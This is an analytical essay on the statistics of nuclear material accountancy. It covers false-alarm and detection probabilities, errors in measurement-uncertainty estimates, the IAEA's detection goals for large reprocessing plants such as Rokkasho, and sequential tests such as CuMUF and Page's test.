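| True σ divided by estimated σ | Nominal 5% | Nominal 1% | Nominal 0.1% |
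| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 0.0005% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 10% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 2.0 | 21% | 12% | 6% |

An error in σ distorts the false-alarm rate more when the nominal rate is stricter. If the estimate of σ is too low by a factor of 1.3, the actual rate is double a nominal 5% but nearly nine times a nominal 0.1%. An inspectorate's promise of one false alarm in a thousand balances therefore depends mainly on how well it knows its own measurement errors.

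Estimates of the size of measurement errors may themselves be imprecise. Bonner and colleagues calculated how much a Grubbs estimate would vary if the whole set of inspections were repeated. With five inspections of ten items each, which they call relatively large, the estimate of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of 11% when the errors were normal, and between 8% and 37% for three other distributions. For the systematic error, it was about 50% for all four distributions. With two inspections of five items each, it was also about 50% for the random error.

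The toy plant illustrates this, since nearly all of its σ is systematic. Suppose the true systematic errors are all 50% larger than estimated, which is one standard deviation off. The true σ is then 2.09 kg, and the threshold of 2.33 kg gives a false-alarm probability of 13%. If the true errors are half the estimates, σ is 0.76 kg and the probability is 0.1%. The nominal figure is 5% in both cases. This is a harsh example, because the estimates for receipts and shipments could be wrong in opposite directions, and a plant with decades of inspections will have better estimates. Even so, the nominal 5% gives the operator little assurance about the actual false-alarm rate.

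Detection probabilities also worsen, which Bonner and colleagues studied with a full simulation. They modelled a generic plant for the electrochemical treatment of nuclear fuel, with one input stream, one output stream, 4 kg of input a month, a stock of 40 kg, random and systematic errors of 1%, and twelve monthly balances a year. They compared 13 statistical tests, setting the thresholds by simulation for a fixed false-alarm rate over the year (5% in their example). Each figure comes from 100,000 simulated runs.

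They then assumed that the estimates of the random and systematic errors were themselves uncertain by 30% and 50%, and recalculated the detection probabilities. They print the results for one loss pattern, in which a thief takes one standard deviation of a monthly balance in each of four consecutive months. Three of the tests illustrate the range:

| Test | Detection if the errors are known | 95% range if they are uncertain |
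| --- | --- | --- |
| Each monthly MUF against a threshold | 15% | 9% to 41% |
| Running total of MUF (CuMUF) | 50% | 11% to 92% |
| Page's test, which looks for a lasting shift, on balances adjusted for their correlation | 100% | 96% to 100% |

The running total was the most sensitive of the 13 tests. A plant that used it and claimed a 50% chance of detecting this loss could really have almost any chance. The detection probability of Page's test hardly changed, which is a good argument for the test, although it catches this loss almost every time, so the figure had little room to fall. The paper announces an assessment of the effect on false-alarm probabilities but prints only the detection figures, so it is unknown how far the actual alarm rates of the 13 tests drift.

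Bonner and colleagues suggest reporting a whole distribution for each error instead of one number. Their method draws trial values for the errors, simulates paired data for each trial, and keeps the 1% of trials whose data look most like the real data. In their tests, intervals meant to contain the true error 95% of the time did so, even when the measurement errors were not normally distributed. This fell to about 90% when the true errors varied more widely than the starting assumptions allowed. With only three inspections of three items, the distribution is still wide, and someone still has to choose a threshold.

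### Rare large errors

The false-alarm calculation also uses the central limit theorem to treat MUF as normally distributed. This is probably a fair approximation near the middle of the distribution for most plants, and Bonner and colleagues cite "years of experience" to support it. But the theorem requires many errors of similar size, and in the toy plant 95% of the variance comes from two, the systematic errors of receipts and shipments. Each may be the sum of several small errors, which would improve the approximation, but this can't be assumed.

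Suppose that in one balance period out of twenty a calibration goes wrong and makes the errors three times as large as usual, and that the inspector knows the overall σ exactly, bad periods included. A nominal false-alarm rate of 5% is then really 3.7%, and a nominal 1% is really 1.2%. These differences matter little. But a nominal 0.1% is really 0.6%, because almost all the false alarms at such a strict threshold come from the bad periods.

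Standard practice tends to leave measurement mistakes out of uncertainty estimates. For one X-ray method, the IAEA reports that its analysts found and removed outliers when deriving the target values. That makes sense for a target that describes normal work, but a σ built from such values excludes the mistakes most likely to set off an alarm.

### Material that nobody measured

The error model multiplies the true amount by a factor close to one, so it covers only measured material and has no term for hold-up, such as powder in a ventilation duct. If hold-up grows by 1 kg in a year, the centre of the toy plant's bell curve moves to 1 kg and the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to 17%, even though σ is correct. If a thorough clean-out recovers that powder the next year, the centre moves to −1 kg and the chance drops to 0.9%.

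When hold-up causes an alarm, the test has correctly detected that 1 kg is missing from the measured stock, but for the inspector the alarm is still false because nobody has diverted anything.

Operators can measure some hold-up from outside the equipment. The target uncertainty for plutonium measured in a glovebox with a neutron counter is 10% random and 5% systematic, so 5 kg spread through one glovebox would be uncertain by about 0.6 kg. The 2022 edition of the target values also has rows for gamma-ray measurements of hold-up in filters, and of uranium hold-up in ventilation systems and process equipment, but all of these rows are blank. The IAEA says it is preparing provisional values. Until someone fills these gaps, σ either leaves out one of the main causes of MUF in a bulk plant or includes it as a guess.

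### Why an operator might overstate sigma

The operator supplies most of the measurements and knows the instruments best, so its estimate of σ is influential. A larger σ raises the alarm threshold. If a plant's true σ is 2 kg and the operator persuades everyone that it is 4 kg, the 5% threshold rises from 3.3 kg to 6.6 kg and the real false-alarm probability falls to 0.05%. If the state takes 6 kg, the chance of detection drops from 91% to 39%. An honest operator would also benefit from fewer false alarms, so an inflated σ is weak evidence of bad intent. However, regulators often limit σ, which gives an operator close to the limit a reason to understate it.

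The IAEA can check the operator's claimed errors in several ways. It compares its own measurements with the operator's, item by item, to estimate the operator's errors independently. At fuel fabrication plants, for example, inspectors regularly take fuel pellets for laboratory analysis. Sintered pellets are so uniform that sampling adds almost no error, so a discrepancy points to the operator's measurement system. The IAEA also compares the claimed errors with the target values to see whether they are normal for that method. If they are much larger, it can invoke the model safeguards agreement, which requires a measurement system that meets the latest international standards or is equivalent in quality. This requirement applies even if the operator has reported the errors of poor instruments honestly.

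The inspector can also check the claimed σ against past balances, because a correctly stated σ should match the scatter of MUF from year to year. If the operator claims 4 kg and ten annual balances scatter by only 2 kg, the claim looks doubtful, because so small a scatter would occur about 1% of the time if the balances were independent. Successive balances are not quite independent, and collecting ten of them takes ten years. An exaggeration by a factor of 1.3 would be much harder to prove, since it lies within the uncertainty of the inspector's own estimate after only a few inspections, but it would still cut the chance of detecting a 6 kg loss at this plant from 91% to 81%.

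## The IAEA's detection goals, and why large plants cannot meet them by accounting alone

With a good estimate of σ, an inspector can calculate how large a loss must be to show up in a plant's accounts. Whether the accounts are sensitive enough depends on what the IAEA wants to detect, which the 1972 model agreement does not quantify.

### Four numbers from an advisory group

The numbers came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts set up in 1975 and appointed by the IAEA's Director General. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group worked on the problem for several years and identified four terms related to the safeguards objective that needed values: significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false-alarm probability. False alarms are not part of the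 objective itself, but setting a detection probability also requires deciding how many false alarms to accept.

SAGSI submitted its values in 1977. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, give the goals for separated plutonium, which is what a reprocessing plant produces:

- The quantity to detect is 8 kg.
- The time allowed is one month after an abrupt diversion, or one year after the start of a gradual one.
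- The detection probability should be at least 90 to 95%.
- The false-alarm probability should be below 5%.

The time is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into finished bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA estimated this conversion time at seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

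Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, thinks the values are too lax. An earlier NRDC report had proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. It estimated that a skilled designer needs only 1 to 3 kg of plutonium for a bomb of 1 to 20 kilotons. The comparison is a little unfair, because the IAEA's 8 kg includes material lost in manufacture. Cochran also calculates that Los Alamos took nine days or less in July 1945 to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He therefore accepts the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for such work, and finds it puzzling that the detection goal is a month. If he is right, a diverter could finish a bomb before the IAEA detected the loss. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a diverter.

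SAGSI described its values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. So a plant is not in breach just because inspectors cannot reach a 90% detection probability there. Most critics nevertheless treat the goals as the standard that safeguards must meet, and much of their disagreement with the agency comes from this.

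### The false-alarm probability in two editions of the glossary

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA discussed the size of α in two entries. In one it wrote that α is "usually set at 0.05 or less". In the other, on type I errors, it called the value "very small" and gave 1% as an example. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA dropped the 5% figure and gave 1% as its example in both entries. The glossary has no legal status and offers examples, not rules, so the change does not prove that inspectors set stricter thresholds now than they did in 2001.

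Both editions justify a small α as a way to reduce the number of discrepancies and false anomalies to investigate. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between the records and what the inspectors find. Under the 2001 definitions, a discrepancy involving a significant quantity or more counts as a possible anomaly.

The IAEA's published detection probabilities determine how many containers inspectors select for checking. In 2001 the "high" level was 90% and the "low" level 20%, and by 2022 the IAEA had added a medium level of 50%. The IAEA warns that the real chance of detection can be lower, because a measurement may miss a container that somebody has tampered with. A material balance at a large plant falls far short of a 90% chance of detecting a diversion with a 1% chance of a false alarm, though someone who reads the two figures a page apart might conclude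 that it achieves this.

### What an annual balance can reveal at 8,000 kg a year

The IAEA has a separate list of expected uncertainties for a whole balance, called the international standards of accountancy. It drew up the list in the 1970s from operating experience and printed the same figures in both editions. Each figure is a relative standard deviation. Multiplying it by the throughput, the amount of material the plant processes in the balance period, gives an expected σ.

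The next table lists these values. The last column, which is calculated here and is not an IAEA figure, gives the largest throughput at which a balance could detect one significant quantity with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm probability. As derived earlier, this requires σ to be at most the significant quantity divided by 3.29. The uranium rows assume low-enriched uranium, with a significant quantity of 75 kg of uranium-235.

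| Type of plant or store | Expected σ, as a share of throughput | Largest throughput that meets the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2,900 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 240 kg of plutonium |
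| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

Accounting alone can meet the detection goal at a uranium fuel factory that handles up to about 190 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year. For a reprocessing plant, the limit is 240 kg of plutonium a year, and the big commercial plants handle far more. Spent fuel contains about 1% plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of fuel a year separates about 8,000 kg. If its measurement uncertainty (σ) is 1% of throughput, σ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

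With α at 5%, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. If somebody takes 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm is

Φ(8/80 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.545) = 6%

The chance of an alarm when nobody has taken anything, α, is 5%. Raising an alarm at random in one year out of twenty would therefore catch the removal of 8 kg almost as often as the accounting does. If α is 1%, as in the 2022 example, the accounting's chance of catching it falls to 1.3%.

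For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. The inspector could instead aim to detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability and accept more false alarms. The threshold would then be 8 − 132 = −124 kg, so the inspector would raise an alarm unless the plant appeared to have *gained* at least 124 kg of plutonium. An honest operator would set off that alarm in 94% of years. Lowering the detection probability to 90%, the bottom of SAGSI's range, would only reduce this to 88%.

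To meet the goal without this absurdity, σ would have to be about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput, which is 33 times smaller than the expected 1%. Yet a plant with a σ of 80 kg passes the IAEA's accuracy check. When the IAEA evaluates a balance, it compares the plant's σ with the international standard, which is exactly 80 kg for a plant this size.

The trouble comes almost entirely from scale, as the same 1% at smaller plants makes clear:

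| Plutonium per year | σ | Chance of detecting 8 kg, α = 5% | Loss detected with 95% probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 2,000 kg | 20 kg | 11% | 66 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |

Cochran slightly overstates the problem. He claims that a state could divert 8 kg without detection over a year from a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, or in about a month from a large plant. The claim about the large plant is roughly right if annual accounts are the only safeguard. But a state with the pilot plant would run a 26% risk of detection (second row of the table). If the plant's balance closes to 0.5%, the better end of Cochran's range, the risk is 64%, which is well short of the detection goal but more than most governments would consider safe.

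His other complaint, that the significant quantity should be about eight times smaller, hardly matters at the large plant. The chance of detecting a loss there is 5.1% for 1 kg and 6.1% for 8 kg, both close to the false-alarm rate.

A low detection probability might still deter a government that greatly fears exposure. In Avenhaus and Zamir's game, when the probability of non-detection is 94%, a state does better by being honest only if it would lose more than 15 times as much from detection as it would gain from cheating undetected. That could be true of some governments, though probably not of the ones that worry inspectors most.

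The IAEA doesn't dispute this arithmetic. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, it wrote that poor measurements and badly accounted material make it possible to hide a removal within the measurement uncertainty, a tactic it calls "diversion into MUF". In the 2022 edition, it added very large inventories and throughputs to these causes and wrote that the probability of detection is then "low".

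### Miller's argument and Lyman's review

Critics outside the agency had made the point long before. In 1990 the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against proliferation, published *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reviewed its argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). In Lyman's account, Miller compared one significant quantity, about 0.1% of the annual plutonium throughput of a plant like Rokkasho, the reprocessing plant that Japan was then planning in the north of its main island, with the measurement errors at such plants, which were typically about 1%, ten times as much.

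Miller used a formula that came from the IAEA. The agency had recognised that large plants could not meet the goal of one significant quantity, and had adopted a looser one, the "accountancy verification goal", which it matched to what a given plant's measurements could detect. The looser goal rested on the "expected accountancy capability":

E = 3.29 × (relative uncertainty) × (throughput between stocktakings)

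This is the smallest loss that a balance detects with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, as with the 263 kg above. For Rokkasho with one stocktaking a year, Miller got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly below 263 kg because Miller must have used a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

On Miller's figures, the alarm threshold is about 123 kg, and a MUF above it would be statistically significant. The 246 kg figure is the loss at which an alarm becomes nearly certain, but a loss of 150 kg would already have a better than even chance of causing one. Lyman is therefore not quite right that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anybody could conclude with 95% certainty that the shortfall was more than measurement error. Accounting alone would still miss the IAEA's detection goal, since even 123 kg is about 15 significant quantities.

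Miller argued that the detection goals should count as performance criteria because the credibility of international safeguards depends on meeting them, and because they push states to run accounting systems strict enough to deter theft by plant insiders. The IAEA had accepted the same numbers only as guidelines. By 1991 it had dropped the "accountancy verification goal" from its inspection criteria, and the term does not appear in the 2001 glossary. Lyman reports that some people saw this as a tightening of standards, and suggests that it may also have been a way to hide how poor the accounts were. There is little evidence for either reading. Concealment would be an odd motive, since the IAEA still publishes the 1% and the significant quantity, and anyone can reproduce Miller's figure from them with simple arithmetic.

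Lyman also argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms. SAGSI's figures date from the 1970s, and since the attacks of September 2001 travellers have accepted airport checks that they would once have refused. He thinks a similar tolerance is reasonable when a missed diversion could lead to a nuclear weapon. The argument has some force at a plant with σ at 4 kg, but at the 8,000 kg plant a higher α achieves nothing useful. If the inspectors there accepted a false alarm every fifth year, the alarm would sound 23% of the time when 8 kg had been diverted and 20% of the time when nothing was missing.

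Nine years later Lyman co-wrote the University of Texas paper on fuel-cycle facilities, which is more cautious about alarms. Kuperman and colleagues write that, in past experience, frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the alarm or switch off the detection system. But their policy conclusion is stricter. They argue against new or larger fuel-cycle plants, especially in states of proliferation concern, until safeguards can meet the detection goals. Their statistical argument is sound, but the ban follows only if the goals are requirements and nothing else can make up for weak accounts.

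### Replies that reduce sigma

Defenders of the system can point to better measurement, smaller balance areas, seals and cameras, on-site inspectors, and the IAEA's newer practice of judging a state as a whole. Only better measurement and smaller balance areas would reduce σ. The rest provide other kinds of evidence.

Better measurement is the most direct solution, but the improvement would have to be enormous. Miller hoped for it in 1990, and Lyman found little sign of it by 2005. His main evidence was that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants was still 1%. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because the IAEA set that figure in the 1970s and had not revised it. Shirley Johnson, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, provides better evidence. Kuperman and colleagues report that in 2006 she considered an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8% and acknowledged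 that the system would still come nowhere close to detecting one significant quantity. On 8,000 kg, that is a σ of 56 to 64 kg, and the chance of detecting 8 kg stays between 6 and 7%.

A plant whose laboratory met all of the IAEA's target values for single measurements would still miss the goal by a wide margin. The targets allow a 0.30% systematic error on a reprocessing plant's input, which comes to 24 kg on 8,000 kg. That is ten times the permitted total, before counting the output, the stock or the waste. Even on the optimistic assumption that technicians recalibrated everything independently each month, the 24 kg would shrink only to about 7 kg.

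Miller also hoped that measurements of plutonium in waste would improve. Some plutonium leaves the process in sludge or stuck to the cut-up metal tubes that held the fuel, where it is hard to measure. Los Alamos and other laboratories developed better neutron counters for this purpose. According to Lyman, these work best on pure, well-characterised material and help only marginally with the impure, uneven mixtures that make up most waste.

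Smaller balances could reduce the other factor in the formula, the throughput. But dividing a plant into successive stages helps little, because all 8,000 kg passes through each main stage. Even at the 0.5% that the IAEA expects of plutonium fuel factories, such a stage would have a σ of 40 kg. Parallel lines would help, because each would carry only part of the flow, but at 1% it would take 33 separate lines of about 240 kg a year, which no operator would build.

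It would also cause more false alarms. With a 5% test on each of 33 lines, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 82% if the errors are independent. To bring the false-alarm probability for the whole plant back to 5%, each line would need an α of about 0.16%. The chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg from a single line then drops from 95% to 63%, and it drops much further if the diverter takes a little from each line.

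The operator can also divide the accounting by time, closing the balance every week or month. Miller's third hope was that one week's throughput would be small enough for an abrupt loss of 8 kg to stand out. Lyman objects that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including the clean-out, the measurements and resolving anomalies. Weekly balances therefore depend on instruments that measure plutonium while it is still in the process.

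### Replies that leave sigma alone

Inspectors have relied more on seals and cameras since the 1990s. In a reprocessing plant, they can seal tanks of plutonium solution and film the pool where spent fuel arrives and the fuel's transfer to the cell where machines chop it up. A camera can show a cask leaving by the wrong door regardless of how accurately anyone measured its contents. If seals and cameras had an 80% chance of catching a removal, for example, and the accounts independently had a 6% chance, the two together would have an 81% chance, so the accounts would add only about one percentage point.

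The 80% figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to find. In 2001 the IAEA wrote that the detection probability of accounting activities "can be quantified", but it gave no figure for the other activities. Kuperman and colleagues point out that a reprocessing plant has a vast number of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks, and that cameras and seals cannot watch many parts of it. They regard these measures as a useful complement to better accounts, not a substitute. Seals also produce false alarms, because a seal that is lost, or removed by anyone other than IAEA staff, counts as a possible anomaly whatever the reason.

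Where a plant handles large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the model agreement allows continuous inspection. Inspectors, who may or may not be permanently present, witness the key operations and record and check measurement and operating data as they arise. This makes it much harder for an operator to invent figures or move material unobserved. But an inspector who watches a technician read a tank gauge gets the same systematic error. Continuous presence is also expensive. In 2009 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, recommended short-notice random inspections instead for operating commercial plants in the nuclear-weapon states, under a proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

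Accounting tests whether 8 kg could leave one plant unnoticed. Under the newer state-level approach, the IAEA considers, step by step, how a particular state could acquire a bomb's worth of material, and tries to make each route risky for the state. For example, a state might divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess it, and convert the product to metal at a hidden site. The agency concentrated on declared material until the 1990s, when it began to change its approach after inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in states whose declared plants they had been checking.

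The intensity of inspection now depends on six state-specific factors, such as the state's safeguards agreement, its technical capabilities and how well it cooperates. The IAEA also sets a performance target for each objective, for example a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. It records these targets in an internal document for each state, so SAGSI's single set of goals is no longer the standard everywhere, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a given plant meets its target.

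When the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may reduce the checks at certain declared plants and allow itself more than a month to detect a diversion. Kuperman and colleagues report that by 2010 it was doing this in 47 states, under what it called "integrated safeguards". They welcome the search for hidden plants and the less predictable inspections, but object to weakening the checks at declared plants in exchange. Weaker checks are safe only if the IAEA can find every hidden plant in the country and nobody can ship the material to a second country for processing. Lyman notes that the IAEA's own Director of Safeguards conceded that the agency's wider powers of access could not guarantee that it would discover all undeclared activities.

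This objection is particularly strong for separated plutonium. A state that takes plutonium oxide from a declared reprocessing plant skips reprocessing, the step that is hardest to hide. It then only has to convert the oxide to metal and shape it, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three weeks. Cochran thinks a small shielded workshop could turn enough plutonium for a few bombs into metal within days. Because this leaves inspectors little to notice outside the plant, the state-level approach is weakest at the kind of plant where accounting is also weakest.

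### Rokkasho

All these replies concern the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, the real counterpart of the 8,000 kg example, with a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 2005, when the plant was in start-up testing, Lyman described it as the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards and its safeguards system as the state of the art. In March 2014 its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, expected commercial operation to begin in 2016. It missed that date, and in August 2024 it postponed completion again, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

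Several countries worked on the safeguards system, starting in the early 1990s, while the plant was still being designed. The accounts start from the measured input of dissolved fuel, and instruments track the solutions through the process so that inspectors need not rely on the yearly stocktaking alone. Samples go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the operator. Lyman attributes this arrangement to cost and convenience, and criticises it because it creates opportunities for tampering.

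In 2005 Lyman had only indirect evidence that the system would miss its goals. He had seen no report claiming that it would meet them, and people had told him privately that it would not. Johnson's statement the next year confirmed that it would miss them. In a 2009 report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, she made the same calculation as above, 1% of 8,000 kg, and gave the resulting 80 kg as the reason the IAEA needs additional measures at such a plant. She suggested that inspectors could carry out many of them during short-notice random inspections. According to Kuperman and colleagues, these measures were not yet in place by 2014.

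The system's developers said its success depended most on open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Japan has largely cooperated, although it sometimes blocks intrusive measures to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA has never accused Japan of blocking them to divert material. Lyman worries about copying the system in a country that doesn't cooperate, because the IAEA would need it most there.

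Rokkasho's Plutonium Inventory Measurement System measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium inside the process equipment. Kuperman and colleagues give its total uncertainty as 6%. If that is one standard deviation, the error in measuring 40 kg of plutonium would by itself reach the 2.4 kg that the detection goal allows.

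## Testing many balances over time

With instruments like Rokkasho's, the operator can close a balance without emptying the plant. Frequent balances of this kind, called near-real-time accountancy, can reveal a loss within weeks instead of at the end of the year. But every balance is another test, so false alarms become more frequent, as they would if the plant ran 33 parallel lines.

### How repetition multiplies false alarms

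Suppose a plant closes twelve monthly balances a year, nobody takes anything, and the errors in the twelve balances are independent. With a 5% false-alarm probability per test, the chance of a year without any alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 54%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 46%. For n tests with probability α each, it is

1 − (1 − α)^n

To bring the false-alarm probability for the year back to 5%, the inspector needs an α of 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or 0.43%, each month. This raises the alarm threshold from 1.645σ to 2.63σ. The next table extends this to other intervals. Its last column gives the chance of detecting a sudden loss of 3.29σ, which a single test with α = 5% detects 95% of the time.

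| Balances per year | Chance of a false alarm in the year, 5% per test | α per test that keeps the year at 5% | Threshold | Chance of catching a sudden 3.29σ loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.64σ | 95% |
| 4 | 19% | 1.3% | 2.23σ | 85% |
| 12 | 46% | 0.43% | 2.63σ | 75% |
| 52 | 93% | 0.10% | 3.09σ | 58% |
| 365 | almost 100% | 0.014% | 3.63σ | 37% |

Here σ is the uncertainty of one balance. It usually shrinks as the period gets shorter, because less material passes through, so frequent testing can still detect a smaller loss in kilograms.

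A false-alarm rate is ambiguous without a unit. An inspectorate can state it per test, per year, or as the average time between false alarms, which is 1/α balance periods if α is the false-alarm probability per test. A monthly test at 5% per test gives a false alarm every 20 months on average. A monthly test at 0.43% per test, or about 5% per year, gives one every 234 months, or about 20 years. A statement that a plant "tests monthly at 5%" could mean either.

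### Why neighbouring balances move in opposite directions

Real balances are not independent, because an error in one closing stock enters the next balance with the opposite sign, as in the toy plant's apparent gain.

Suppose the only errors are independent errors in measuring the stock, each with variance v. Each MUF then contains two of them, so its variance is 2v. The MUFs of neighbouring months share one error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −v and their correlation is −v/2v = −0.5.

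The model plant of Bonner and colleagues, with 4 kg of input a month and 40 kg in stock, comes close to this. The correlation is −0.48 between the balances of neighbouring months and +0.01 between all others. The +0.01 comes from calibration errors in receipts and shipments, which push every month's balance the same way. If the same plant holds only 4 kg, these errors matter more, and the correlations become +0.17 for neighbouring months and +0.33 for the others. The negative correlation therefore appears in plants whose stock is large compared with the monthly flow.

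Statisticians remove the correlation by testing how far each balance departs from what the earlier ones predict. The result has the unlovely name SITMUF, for standardised independent transformed MUF. Take σ = 1 kg, a correlation of −0.48, and a MUF of +2 kg in the first month:

1. The first month's MUF divided by its σ gives +2.
2. If the gap was only a stocktaking error, part of it should return. The prediction for the second month is −0.48 × 2 = −0.96 kg.
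3. Suppose the second month's MUF is exactly zero. It is 0.96 kg above the prediction.
4. The standard deviation of this difference is √(1 − 0.48²) = 0.88 kg, so the second SITMUF value is 0.96 / 0.88 = +1.1.

The balance looks perfect on its own, but it is now a mild warning because 2 kg went missing on paper and did not come back. Each later month's prediction uses all the earlier balances. Shoman credits Pike and Woods with the idea and Picard with a convenient way to calculate it. In Picard's method, the analyst splits the covariance matrix Σ (the table of the balances' variances and covariances) into a triangular matrix C times its transpose, then multiplies the list of MUFs by the inverse of C.

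One advantage of the transformation is that the alarm threshold depends only on the number of balances, not on the plant's particular correlations. Another is that the predictions improve as balances accumulate, which makes a later loss easier to detect. In the extreme case where stock errors are the only errors, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks from σ in the first month towards 0.71σ.

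### Three tests on the same eight months

Consider an invented series of eight independent monthly balances with σ = 1 kg, in which somebody starts taking 1 kg a month in month 5:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance (kg) | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Running total, CuMUF | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
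| Page's score | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The simplest test compares each balance with the monthly threshold of 2.63 kg. The largest value is 2.1 kg, so there is no alarm.

CuMUF is the sum of all balances so far. The sum of eight independent balances has a standard deviation of √8 = 2.83 kg, so an inspector who tests it once, after month 8, with a 5% false-alarm probability, raises an alarm if the total is above 4.65 kg. The total is 4.0 kg, so again there is no alarm. If the inspector tested the total every month, the thresholds would have to be higher to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%.

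Page's test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, is a running total that can't fall below zero:

new score = max(old score + balance − k, 0)

The inspector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold h. Here k is 0.5 and h is 4, so the alarm comes in month 8, when 4 kg is missing.

Each month the test subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate. A good choice for k is half the monthly loss the inspector wants to detect, in units of σ, so 0.5 for a loss of 1σ a month. A k of 1.5 would suit a sudden loss of 3σ, but in this series it would leave the score at only 1.0 after eight months. The threshold h sets the false-alarm rate. For k = 0.5 and h = 4, a standard approximation gives about 340 months between false alarms, or around a 3% chance of one in a year.

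The series favors Page's test because the theft starts after two apparent gains, which lower the running total but leave Page's score at zero. If the theft had started in month 1, no earlier gains would have lowered the running total.

Sandia's software for this test is worth checking against the formula before use. The code listing in Shoman's manual adds the previous month's *balance* where the formula has the previous *score*. If that is not a misprint, the program's test uses only the current and previous months' balances.

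### Sudden and gradual losses

An abrupt loss falls within one balance period, and a protracted loss is spread over several. Simulations by Bonner and colleagues show that no test is best for both. The table gives detection probabilities for their plant with 40 kg in stock, at a false-alarm probability of 5% for the whole year. The protracted loss is 0.3σ in each of twelve months, and the abrupt loss is 3σ in one month, where σ is the uncertainty of a monthly balance. The year-end row follows from the measurement errors they assume and does not appear in their paper.

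| Test | Gradual loss | Sudden, month 1 | Sudden, month 6 | Sudden, month 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each monthly MUF against a threshold | 7% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Each monthly SITMUF against a threshold | 20% | 65% | 89% | 81% |
| CuMUF, tested every month | 26% | 91% | 64% | 18% |
| Page's test on SITMUF | 71% | 82% | 99% | 56% |
| Two Page's tests on SITMUF, with large and small k | 74% | 83% | 98% | 80% |
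| One test on the whole year's balance | 73% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Best possible test if the inspector knew the pattern | 82% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Testing each month separately detects a gradual loss only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm probability. The year-end balance detects the same loss 73% of the time because it covers the whole loss, while each month's share is too small to stand out.

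CuMUF detects early losses very well and late losses badly, because by December the total carries a year of accumulated error. Page's test alone is weak against a loss in the last month, when the score has no time to build up. Adding a second Page's test with a large k fixes this and barely weakens detection of other losses, so the pair looks like the best general choice for this plant.

In the version of the plant with 4 kg in stock, the best possible test catches the gradual loss only 15% of the time, and Page's tests catch it 9% to 13% of the time. These rates are less alarming than they look because the loss is also much smaller. Losses are set in units of the monthly σ, which falls from 0.57 kg to 0.10 kg with the smaller stock, so the gradual loss is about 0.35 kg over the year instead of 2.1 kg. Calibration errors still add up to about 0.7 kg over the year, about twice the loss, which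 makes the loss hard to detect.

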